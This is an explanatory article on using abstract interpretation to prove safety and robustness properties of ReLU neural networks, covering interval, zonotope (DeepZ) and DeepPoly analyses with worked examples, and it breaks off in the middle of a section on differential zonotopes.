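# What abstract interpretation can and cannot prove about neural networks

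## Networks, input regions and the three questions a verifier can be asked

Abstract interpretation is a technique for proving that a program behaves acceptably on every input in a given set, without running it on each one. Applied to a neural network, it computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on a chosen region of inputs. If that set contains no forbidden output, the network is safe on the whole region. If it does contain one, the analysis is inconclusive, because the set may also contain outputs that the network never produces.

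Abstract interpretation is a technique in formal verification, which proves facts about programs mathematically. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) attributes the growing interest in verifying neural networks mostly to the car and aircraft industries. Avionics engineers already use abstract interpretation to show that conventional flight programs of up to a few million lines have no run-time errors. Neural networks are harder to specify. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*), so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly. Verifiers therefore check narrower claims that can be defined exactly.

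### ReLU networks

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel intensities or sensor readings, and returns another list. The networks considered here alternate two operations. An affine map computes each output by multiplying the inputs by fixed weights, summing the products and adding a constant called the bias. For a whole layer, this is z = Wx + b, where W is the matrix of weights and b is the vector of biases. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces each negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

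*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) works through a layer of two neurons with the input (2, 3, 1). One neuron has weights (1, 0, 2) and bias −1, so its sum is 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3 and its output is 3. The other has weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0, so its sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The next layer receives (3, 0) as its input, and the process repeats up to the final layer, which usually omits the ReLU. Convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, fit the same scheme because *AI2* rewrites each one as a large matrix in which the same few weights recur.

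The only nonlinearity in such a network is each ReLU's bend at zero. Where every ReLU's input stays on one side of zero, the network is a single affine function. Each additional ReLU doubles the number of possible on/off patterns, which is why exact answers take so much computation for large networks.

A classifier has one output per class and chooses the class with the largest output.

### Input regions and adversarial inputs

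The input region, written X, is the set of inputs that the proof must cover. It is usually a box around one input c, containing every x whose coordinates each differ from the matching coordinate of c by at most some ε. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1. Each pixel can change independently of the others, so this box contains slightly brighter and darker copies of the digit, and copies with faint noise. It generally does not contain the same digit moved one pixel to the left, because that shift changes some pixels at the edge of a stroke by almost the full range from black to white.

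A box need not have a natural centre. Albarghouthi describes a region of inputs to a neural network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. In this region, the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, its speed is low and the aircraft's own speed is high. Together with the limits of the sensors, these inequalities define a box.

Boxes of this kind matter because a network can fail on an input very close to one it handles well. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed each pixel value by 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, using the gradient of the network's error to decide whether to raise or lower it. A person cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.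 A wrongly classified input inside the region is called an adversarial input.

### Safety properties and three questions about them

A safety property is a claim that no input in X produces a forbidden output. It is convenient to write every such claim in one form,

g(x) ≤ c for all x in X,

where g is a number computed from the network's outputs and c is a threshold. In the collision-avoidance example, g is the score that the network gives to the action "do nothing", and c is 1,500. (The system takes the action with the lowest score, so a low value means that the aircraft does not swerve away from a distant intruder.) For a classifier with correct label t, g can be the largest output among the wrong labels minus the output for t, with c = 0. A negative g means that t wins. A value of exactly zero is a tie, and an engineer who wants to rule out ties can set c slightly below zero. The resulting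 claim, that no input in the box changes the label, is a robustness property.

A counterexample is a concrete input x in X with g(x) > c. For a robustness property, the counterexamples are the adversarial inputs. The maximum error, M*, is the largest value that g takes on X. It exists because g is continuous and the box is closed and bounded.

An engineer can now put three different questions to a verifier.

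| Question | Logical form | What an answer consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Does the property hold? | ∀x ∈ X: g(x) ≤ c | a proof that covers all of X |
| If not, which input breaks it? | find x ∈ X with g(x) > c | one input, a witness |
| How large can the error get? | M* = max g(x) over x ∈ X | a number, with a proof that g never exceeds it and an input that attains it |

The maximum error M* is the most informative of the three answers. Comparing M* with c settles the universal claim, and if M* exceeds c, the input that attains it is a counterexample. The other two answers only bound M*. A proof of g(x) ≤ c shows that M* is at most c, though it could be far lower. A counterexample with g(x) = v shows that M* is at least v.

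The answers also differ in how hard they are to check. Confirming a counterexample only requires checking that it lies in the box and running the network on it once, however it was found, but no single run can confirm a claim about every input in the box.

The universal claim is true exactly when no witness against it exists. Some methods that answer the yes-or-no question also supply a witness whenever the answer is no. Urban and Miné describe verifiers that write the network and the negation of the property as a system of constraints, so that any solution of the system is a counterexample and the absence of a solution is a proof. Abstract interpretation can prove the universal claim, but when it fails to do so, it has not shown that the claim is false and it gives no witness.

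### An example network

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to illustrate most of the subject:

y = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

The first layer computes x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and applies a ReLU to each. The output layer adds the results. The input region is the unit square, [0,1]², which is the box of half-width 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5).

On this square the network computes the larger of its two inputs, y = max(x₁, x₂). Since x₂ is never negative, ReLU(x₂) is x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the other ReLU gives x₁ − x₂, and the sum is x₂ + x₁ − x₂ = x₁. If x₁ < x₂, the other ReLU gives 0 and the sum is x₂. This can fail outside the square. At (−2, −1), for example, both ReLUs give 0, although the larger input is −1.

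The true range of the output is exactly [0,1], because the larger of two numbers in [0,1] is also in [0,1], and every value v in that interval occurs at the input (v, v). With g(x) = y, the maximum error M* is 1, and the error reaches this value everywhere on the edges x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

We use two properties as tests below. The property y ≤ 1.2 is true by a margin of 0.2. The property y ≤ 0.9 is false, and a counterexample is (0.95, 0.2), where y = ReLU(0.2) + ReLU(0.75) = 0.95. We can answer all three questions for a network this small with a few lines of algebra. A verifier needs a mechanical procedure that also works for networks with many thousands of neurons and no recognisable formula.

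### Reachable sets, soundness and completeness

The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network produces on X. For the example network, it is the interval [0,1]. A property is true if and only if the reachable set contains no forbidden output. Computing this set exactly often takes too much computation, so verifiers work with sets that contain it or are contained in it.

An over-approximation contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If an analysis of the example network returns the interval [0, 1.1], every actual output is at most 1.1, which proves y ≤ 1.2. If it returns [0, 1.3], the interval is still a correct enclosure, but it contains values the property forbids, such as 1.25. Although no input in the square produces 1.25, the analysis cannot distinguish it from an actual output, so it cannot prove the property.

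An under-approximation contains only reachable outputs, so it can show that a property fails but not that it holds for every output. The outputs from a few test runs form an under-approximation. Running the example network at (0.2, 0.4) and (0.95, 0.2) gives the set {0.4, 0.95}. The network can output 0.95, so y ≤ 0.9 is false. Neither output is above 1.2, but this doesn't show that y ≤ 1.2 for the inputs that weren't tested.

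A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. It is harder to prove many true properties while staying sound. A verifier that relies on over-approximation is sound because its sets contain every output the network can produce for the inputs considered. It is generally incomplete because those sets can also contain outputs the network cannproduce, and if some of these violate a true property, the verifier may fail to prove it. In the analysis of ordinary software, a warning caused by such over-approximation is usually called a false alarm.

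Urban and Miné note that no automatic tool can decide correctness for every computer program, which follows from Rice's theorem. This limit does not apply to ReLU networks, because they have finitely many on/off patterns and a procedure can in principle check them all. Verifiers that are both sound and complete therefore exist for these networks, but running time limits them because the problem is NP-complete.

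### Why testing cannot prove a universal claim

Testing can refute a property, and is often the quickest way to do so. Inputs that violate y ≤ 0.9 fill 19% of the unit square, so twenty random tests have about a 98.5% chance of finding at least one. Rarer violations are harder to find. The property y ≤ 0.999 is also false, but its counterexamples fill only 0.2% of the square, and a thousand random tests miss all of them about 14% of the time.

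Passed tests alone cannot prove a true property such as y ≤ 1.2, because the square contains infinitely many points and only finitely many can be tested. They can prove it when combined with a bound on how fast the output can change. The larger of two numbers changes by at most 0.1 if neither number changes by more than 0.1. In a grid of 36 test points with spacing 0.2, every point of the square is within 0.1 of some test point in both coordinates. The largest output on the grid is 1, so no output on the square exceeds 1.1. This proof is valid, but it depends on the bound, which came from analysing the function. The grid is also impractical for images, since even two test values for each of 784 pixels give about 10²³⁶ grid points.

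A digital computer stores numbers with finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many images, but there are still too many to check one by one. Gehr and colleagues count more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images when 84 bright pixels in an image of the digit 8 may each become brighter.

Random tests are especially bad at finding adversarial inputs. Take a single neuron with n inputs whose weights all have magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the worst direction for its weight, the sum shifts by εmn. If each input moves by ε in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about εm√n. For n = 784, the worst case is 28 times the typical one. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images they made for it. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, the error rate on such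 images was still between 86% and 91%, depending on the noise. Training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%. A network can therefore classify many random points in a box correctly and still fail at points that a deliberate search finds easily. But adversarial inputs may still exist when a search finds none.

### Origin in program analysis

The idea of computing with sets to cover all inputs at once is older than the current interest in neural networks. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a general theory for analysing programs without executing them. *History of Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2021) traces the first full account to a report that Patrick and Radhia Cousot wrote in Grenoble in September 1975. In one of the report's examples, a loop starts a counter at 1 and adds 1 for as long as the counter is at most 10. The analysis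 gives a final value of at least 11, with no upper limit. This range is correct but much too wide, because the counter always ends at exactly 11.

Gehr and colleagues extended abstract interpretation to neural networks with ReLU and convolutional layers. In their example of the brightened 8, one pass of the analysis through a convolutional network proved that the network correctly labels every image in a set of more than 10¹¹⁵⁴.

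## How abstract interpretation computes bounds layer by layer

Abstract interpretation goes through a network's layers in the same order as an ordinary run, but at each layer it computes a set of possible values instead of a single one. It represents these sets with shapes that a modest number of coefficients can describe, such as boxes. The true set of values after a layer rarely has such a shape, so the analysis replaces it with a somewhat larger shape that contains it.

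### Shapes and sound transformers

The abstract domain is the family of permitted shapes, and an abstract element, written a, describes one of these shapes. The concretization function γ maps a to the set of points it describes. If a is the pair of intervals ([0, 1], [−1, 1]), then γ(a) is the rectangle of all points (v₁, v₂) with 0 ≤ v₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ v₂ ≤ 1. The computer proves facts about the infinitely many points in γ(a) by computing with only the four numbers in a.

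How tightly a shape can fit a set of points depends on the domain. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) encloses the four points (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1) in three shapes. The smallest box around them is a square with area 4. The paper's zonotope, which in the plane is a polygon symmetric about its centre, has area 3. An unrestricted polygon can have the four points as its corners, which gives it an area of 2.

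Each layer of the network applies a function f. The matching abstract transformer, f#, takes an element that describes the layer's inputs and returns one that describes its outputs. The transformer is sound if, for every element a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The left side is the exact set of results when f is applied to every point of the shape. The right side is the shape that the analysis computes. The condition requires the computed shape to contain every possible result, but does not limit how much else it contains.

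### Why the final shape contains every output

A network with layers f₁, …, fₘ maps an input region X₀ to the sets Xₖ = fₖ(Xₖ₋₁), where Xₖ is the exact set of values that layer k produces and Xₘ is the reachable set. The analysis starts from an element a₀ with X₀ ⊆ γ(a₀) and computes aₖ = fₖ#(aₖ₋₁) for each layer in turn. The claim is that Xₖ ⊆ γ(aₖ) for every k.

For k = 0 this is how a₀ was chosen. Now suppose the claim holds for layer k − 1. Then

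Xₖ = fₖ(Xₖ₋₁) ⊆ fₖ(γ(aₖ₋₁)) ⊆ γ(fₖ#(aₖ₋₁)) = γ(aₖ).

The first inclusion holds because applying a function to a larger set cannot remove any results. The second is the soundness condition for layer k. By induction, the claim holds for the last layer, so γ(aₘ) contains the reachable set and the verifier is sound. Yang and colleagues state the same theorem.

The argument relies on one fact about each layer and none about the whole network, so a researcher who invents a new abstract transformer has to check only that transformer. Albarghouthi traces this style of proof to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a factorial program correct by proving a lemma about each instruction and then combining the lemmas. The formulas below assume exact arithmetic, and a program that rounds numbers needs further precautions.

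### Intervals

The simplest domain gives each neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u. For an affine neuron z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the sum is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and each input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. This gives

lower bound of z = b + Σ (max(0, wᵢ)·lᵢ + min(0, wᵢ)·uᵢ),

upper bound of z = b + Σ (max(0, wᵢ)·uᵢ + min(0, wᵢ)·lᵢ).

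A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

For the example network, write z₁ = x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ for the inputs of the two ReLUs, and h₁ and h₂ for their outputs. The analysis runs as follows:

1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1].
2. The affine layer gives z₁ ∈ [0, 1] and z₂ ∈ [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].
3. The ReLUs give h₁ ∈ [0, 1] and h₂ ∈ [0, 1].
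4. The output y = h₁ + h₂ lies in [0 + 0, 1 + 1] = [0, 2].

The true range is [0, 1], so the upper bound is twice as large as it should be. The intervals from the first three steps are exact, so the excess comes from the final addition. An output of 2 would require h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, but h₁ equals 1 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ equals 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The intervals do not record that both neurons depend on x₂, so the addition combines two maximum values that never occur together.

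The same loss can occur without any ReLU. Yang and colleagues let x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1], compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and add the results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies in [0, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] + [−1, 1] = [−1, 3]. They fix this with symbolic propagation, which stores a linear formula for each neuron alongside its interval. The two x₂ terms then cancel, and the analysis returns [0, 2].

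This remedy stops working at an unstable neuron, a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive on the region. No single linear formula describes its output, so Yang and colleagues represent the output with a new variable that has its own interval and no link to the inputs. On the example network, h₁ keeps the formula x₂, but h₂ becomes a new variable s in [0, 1]. The network's output is then x₂ + s, and its upper bound is still 2. A tighter bound requires some linear relation between an unstable ReLU's input and output.

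### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The graph of the ReLU on this interval is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with those three corners, and three inequalities define it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. The first two inequalities hold because max(0, z) is at least 0 and at least z. The third means that the graph of max(0, z) lies on or below the chord, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) checks the third inequality in two cases. If z is negative, h is 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z is not negative, h is z, and the inequality becomes z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l). This simplifies to −lz ≤ −lu, which is true because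 −l is positive and z ≤ u.

For the unstable neuron in the example network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the triangle is h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z₂ and h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.5. Its area is 0.5. The interval analysis in effect encloses the same graph in the rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1], whose area is 2.

A linear programming solver maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. It can use all three sides of the triangle for every unstable neuron, but it is slow on large networks. Zonotopes and linear bounds each replace the triangle with a larger shape that is easier to propagate through later layers.

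### Zonotopes and the DeepZ rule

In a zonotope, the value of each neuron is a centre plus multiples of some unknowns:

v = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + … + αₚεₚ, with every εᵢ between −1 and 1.

The unknowns εᵢ are noise symbols. The range of v runs from α₀ minus the sum of the magnitudes of the other coefficients to α₀ plus that sum. The neurons' formulas all use the same symbols, so two neurons with ε₂ in their formulas vary together when ε₂ varies. The analysis loses no precision at affine layers because it multiplies and adds coefficients, and opposite terms cancel as in ordinary algebra.

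Stable ReLUs lose nothing either. If the input is never negative, the output has the same formula as the input, and if the input is never positive, the output is 0. For unstable neurons, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced a rule in 2018 as part of a verifier named DeepZ. They enclose the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. With a small slope, the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. With a large slope, it is λ(−l)(u − l), which grows with λ. The two expressions are equal at λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the chord, and there the parallelogram is smallest. The resulting rule is

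h = λz + μ + με_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The lower side of the parallelogram is λz and the upper side is λz + 2μ, which is the chord. The new noise symbol ε_new stands for the unknown height between them. The rule is sound because λ lies between 0 and 1, which keeps λz on or below the ReLU, and because the ReLU never rises above the chord, as we saw with the triangle relaxation. The parallelogram has area −ul, twice that of the triangle.

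On the example network the steps are:

1. The inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂.
2. The affine layer gives z₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, with range [0, 1], and z₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂, with range [−1, 1].
3. The first ReLU is stable, so h₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂.
4. The second is unstable, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃.
5. The output is y = 0.75 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, with range [0, 1.5].

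The symbol ε₂, which stands for the variation in x₂, has coefficient 0.5 in h₁ and −0.25 in h₂, so the two partly cancel and leave 0.25 in the sum. Without that cancellation, the output range would be [−0.5, 2], the sum of the separate ranges of h₁ and h₂.

The parallelogram also gives h₂ on its own a looser range, [−0.5, 1], than the interval [0, 1] did. A ReLU never returns a negative number, but the parallelogram's lower side has to be parallel to the chord, so it drops below zero whenever z is negative.

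### Linear bounds and back-substitution

DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues presented in 2019, drops the requirement that the upper and lower sides be parallel. It gives each neuron linear upper and lower bounds in terms of earlier neurons, and a numerical range. An abstract element therefore describes all the neurons computed so far, not just those in the latest layer. The induction argument also works for these elements.

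For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is again the chord. The triangle has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and DeepPoly uses only the one that encloses the smaller area. The area is u(u − l)/2 with h ≥ 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with h ≥ z, so DeepPoly picks h ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and h ≥ z otherwise. Keeping both sides would be sound and tighter, but a neuron that adds p unstable ReLUs would then have 2ᵖ lower bounds, one for each combination of sides.

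The analysis computes each neuron's numerical range by back-substitution. To find an upper bound, it starts from the neuron's formula and replaces each earlier neuron with a bound in terms of the layer before it, using the upper bound if the earlier neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower bound if it is negative. It repeats this until only network inputs remain, then substitutes the limits of the input box to get a number. For a lower bound, it swaps the two choices.

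The upper bound for the example network takes four steps:

1. Start with y = h₁ + h₂.
2. The first ReLU is stable, so h₁ = x₂. The second satisfies h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.5. Hence y ≤ x₂ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5.
3. Substitute z₂ = x₁ − x₂ to get y ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5.
4. On the unit square the right-hand side is at most 1.5.

For the lower bound, u = −l, so the two areas are equal and DeepPoly uses h₂ ≥ 0. Then y ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, and the range is [0, 1.5]. In the upper bound, x₂ appears with coefficients 1 and −0.5, and DeepPoly combines these terms before substituting a number for x₂. Substituting the range of h₂ immediately would have given an upper bound of 2.

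DeepPoly and DeepZ produce the same interval here, and the full triangle relaxation would not lower its upper bound, because that bound depends only on the chord, which all three share. At the input (1, 1), z₂ is 0 and the ReLU returns 0, but the chord allows h₂ to be 0.5, which accounts for the whole gap between 1.5 and the true maximum of 1. None of the analyses can prove the true property y ≤ 1.2. Zonotopes and linear bounds can prove y ≤ 1.6, which intervals cannot.

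Singh and colleagues give an example with a somewhat larger network, which has two inputs in [−1, 1], two hidden layers and two outputs. One neuron of the second hidden layer receives ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Adding the upper bounds of the two ReLUs gives an upper bound of 4 on this sum. Back-substitution gives a bound of 3, and the true maximum is 2.

The next step is to prove that the first output always exceeds the second. The analysis puts the first output in [1, 5.5] and the second in [0, 2]. These intervals overlap, and subtracting them shows only that the difference is at least −1. DeepPoly instead treats the difference as one more affine neuron and back-substitutes from there. A term that appears in both outputs cancels, and the resulting bounds on the difference are [1, 4]. Since the difference is always positive, the property holds. For a classifier with r classes, DeepPoly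 does the same with r − 1 differences, one for each wrong label. In the notation g(x) ≤ c, this means passing the outputs' differences through the analysis instead of computing them afterwards from separate output ranges.

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same kind of calculation. It bounds each activation function between two lines and carries the bounds back to the inputs.

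### What the domains record and what they cost

| Domain | Information stored for each neuron | Enclosure of an unstable ReLU | Range for the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a lower and an upper number | rectangle | [0, 2] |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | coefficients of noise symbols that all neurons share | parallelogram | [0, 1.5] |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | two linear formulas over earlier neurons, and a range | triangle with one lower side | [0, 1.5] |
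| True range | | | [0, 1] |

An interval analysis takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds. It does not track relations between neurons.

The time a zonotope analysis takes depends on the number of noise symbols. An affine layer updates the coefficient of every symbol in every neuron, so with p symbols it takes about p times the work of an ordinary run. An image of 784 independently varying pixels starts with 784 symbols, and each unstable neuron adds another. A larger box makes more neurons unstable, which slows the analysis. When Singh and colleagues ran DeepZ on a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits, the average time per image rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 17 seconds at ε = 0.3.

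Back-substitution takes more computation than any other step in DeepPoly. In a network with m layers of at most n neurons each, bounding one neuron takes on the order of n²m operations, according to Singh and colleagues. Bounding all the neurons takes up to n³m², so doubling the depth can quadruple the work. The user can shorten the calculation by stopping at an intermediate layer and substituting the numerical ranges there, but this gives looser bounds. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can bound many of them at once.

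DeepPoly's enclosure of a single ReLU is never larger in area than DeepZ's, and often smaller. For example, if the input ranges over [−3, 1], the rectangle has area 4, DeepZ's parallelogram 3, DeepPoly's triangle 2 and the full triangle 1.5. DeepPoly's and DeepZ's areas are equal when u = −l, as in the example network. A smaller area at each neuron usually leads to a tighter bound at the output, but does not guarantee one.

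### From AI² to networks with millions of neurons

AI², a 2018 system by Gehr and colleagues, already used zonotopes, but with a general-purpose rule for ReLU. It split the shape into a part where the neuron's input was positive and a part where it was negative, set the neuron to zero in the second part, and joined the two parts in a new zonotope. The join was slow and added many unreachable points. Later that year, DeepZ replaced this rule with the formula given above, which changes only the neuron it is applied to and takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols.

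On a digit classifier with 610 hidden units, Singh and colleagues compared AI² and DeepZ with Fast-Lin, the linear-bound method of *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved exactly the same share of the robustness properties, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. AI² was slower than both and proved far fewer properties. DeepPoly, added to the comparison in 2019, proved the most and took the least time. Gehr and Martin Vechev co-authored the papers on AI², DeepZ and DeepPoly, so these results come from developers of the newer systems who also developed AI².

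The largest network in the DeepZ experiments had 88,500 hidden units. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that extends the analysis to networks with millions. (The first author is Avaljot Singh. Gagandeep Singh, who led the work on DeepZ and DeepPoly, is a co-author.) Much of the work in an analysis such as DeepPoly depends only on the network's architecture. In a convolutional layer, for example, each neuron reads a small window of the previous layer, so the positions of most zero coefficients can be determined without the weights or input region. Older implementations recompute this structure on every run. Scepter computes it once, in advance, and generates a program that contains little besides the arithmetic. This makes the analysis faster but, in exact arithmetic, leaves the bounds unchanged.

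Scepter's developers tested eight analyses on 44 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. Scepter's version of DeepPoly completed on the image classifiers ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. No other DeepPoly implementation they tested completed on a network larger than ResNet34, which has about 968,000 neurons. The largest network DeepZ completed on was ResNet18, with 558,000. Interval analysis needs so much less computation that two older tools could already run it on VGG-16, and Scepter takes about 2.4 seconds per image.

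An analysis completes if the program computes output bounds before it runs out of time or memory, but those bounds may be too loose to prove anything useful. The interval analysis of the example network completes at once but cannot prove y ≤ 1.2. The same problem occurs at a realistic size. On the digit network with 34,688 hidden units, the share of images that DeepZ proved robust fell from 97% to 79% and then 37% as the half-width ε of the box increased from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3, even though the average run still took only seconds. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter certifies ResNet50 and VGG-16, but we cannot tell from the neuron counts and completion times alone for what share of images, or for how large a box, a proof succeeds.

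Speed can still lead to more proofs if the verifier splits the input region into pieces and analyses each separately, because bounds are usually tighter on smaller regions. Scepter's developers tested this on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone, allowing 25 seconds for each property. They ran the same splitting procedure with DeepPoly bounds from Scepter and from an older library, auto_LiRPA. The procedure settled 12 properties with auto_LiRPA and all 80 with Scepter, which processed a median of 6.27 million pieces per second.

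## What a successful analysis proves

### From the computed set to a safety proof

Let R be the reachable set, A the set of outputs that the analysis computes, and F the set of forbidden outputs. The induction argument gives R ⊆ A, so if A and F are disjoint, R and F are too. In that case, no input in X produces a forbidden output, and the safety property holds.

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a paper on fairness certificates for language models, describes the procedure for zonotopes. The verifier encloses the inputs in a zonotope, propagates it through every layer, and checks whether the final zonotope A intersects an unsafe set F. If F consists of all outputs with g > c, the verifier only has to compare the upper bound of g on A with c.

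The set A usually contains outputs that the network never produces. These extra outputs can prevent the proof of a true property, such as y ≤ 1.2 for the example network, but they cannot lead to a false proof. A proof requires only that A contain every actual output and no forbidden ones. DeepZ's set [0, 1.5] includes the unreachable value 1.3, but this does not affect the proof of y ≤ 1.6, which permits that value. Even with a loose enclosure, interval analysis proves y ≤ 2 on the unit square as conclusively as an exact calculation would.

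### Claims about a single run

Local robustness is the property that researchers verify most often. For a classifier with outputs f₁, …, fᵣ, a label t and a box of half-width ε around c, it is

fⱼ(x) − fₜ(x) < 0 for every j ≠ t and every x in the box.

For a digit classifier, the verifier has to prove nine negative upper bounds. If t is the network's own answer at c, the proof shows that the answer is the same throughout the box, but not that it is correct.

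Verifiers for collision avoidance usually work on the ACAS Xu networks, which Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call a standard benchmark. The network they use has five inputs that describe the encounter between two aircraft, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and five outputs, one score for each manoeuvre it can advise. Write s₀ for the score of "do nothing". The rule for distant intruders that Albarghouthi describes is then

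s₀(x) ≤ 1,500 for every x with distance ≥ 55,947 feet, own speed ≥ a and intruder's speed ≤ b,

where a and b are fixed speeds. One upper bound is enough to prove it.

Other rules forbid a piece of advice. Suppose the system must never advise "do nothing" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. The lowest score wins, so the rule is

min(s₁(x), …, s₄(x)) < s₀(x) for every x in X.

A verifier can prove this by finding one manoeuvre j for which sⱼ − s₀ is negative on the whole region. The rule can be true even if no such manoeuvre exists, because a left turn might score lower than s₀ in one half of the region and a right turn in the other half. The verifier then has to split the region or consider several scores together.

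Output-range limits have the form

l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in X.

Lower and upper bounds on a network's output f amount to two upper bounds, one on f and one on −f. An engineer might use them to show that a controller never outputs a steering angle beyond the vehicle's limits.

### Claims that compare two runs

Some properties concern how outputs relate to one another. A network is monotone in input i if raising that input never lowers the output:

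f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x and x′ are in X, xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and the other coordinates are equal.

A lender might want a credit score f(x) never to fall as income x rises. Violating this property takes a pair of runs. To put it into the form g ≤ c, an engineer can build a larger network g that contains two copies of f, takes a pair of incomes (x, x′) with x ≤ x′, and returns f(x) − f(x′). The property holds if g ≤ 0 for every such pair.

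Analysing the copies separately gives poor bounds. For the example network, the computed range is [0, 1.5] for each copy and therefore [−1.5, 1.5] for their difference. Zonotopes give tighter bounds but still lose information at unstable neurons. If both copies receive the same input, the true difference is exactly 0. But in DeepZ, the unstable neuron adds a separate noise symbol in each copy, with coefficient 0.25. These two symbols do not cancel, so the computed difference ranges over [−0.5, 0.5].

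A better method is to bound the difference itself, layer by layer. Suppose x₁ rises by d in the example network. Then z₁ stays the same and z₂ rises by d. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so h₂ rises by between 0 and d, and so does y. If x₂ rises by d instead, h₁ rises by d, while z₂ falls by d and h₂ falls by at most d, so y again rises by between 0 and d. The network is therefore monotone in both inputs.

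Differential zonotopes make this calculation systematic. The analysis propagates one zonotope for each run and a third for the difference between them. Athavale's group uses them to prove global robustness, which concerns all pairs of nearby inputs in a region. The obvious definition is

class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) for all x, x′ in X with |x − x′| ≤ ε.

No useful classifier gives the same label to every two inputs within ε of each other, because inputs on either side of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together. Athavale and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to confident classifications, where confidence is the probability that the softmax function assigns to the network's chosen class. In the asymmetric version, if the confidence at x exceeds a threshold τ, every input within ε of x must receive the same label as x. The symmetric version requires equal labels only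 if the confidence exceeds τ at both inputs. Suppose a network labels a picture a dog with 95% confidence and an altered copy within ε of it a cat with 60% confidence. With τ = 0.8, this pair violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. The symmetric property is weaker, but it is reasonable if a person reviews every classification below the threshold.

The two runs need inputs that can differ, but only by ε. For one input in [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, the encoding is

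x = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃.

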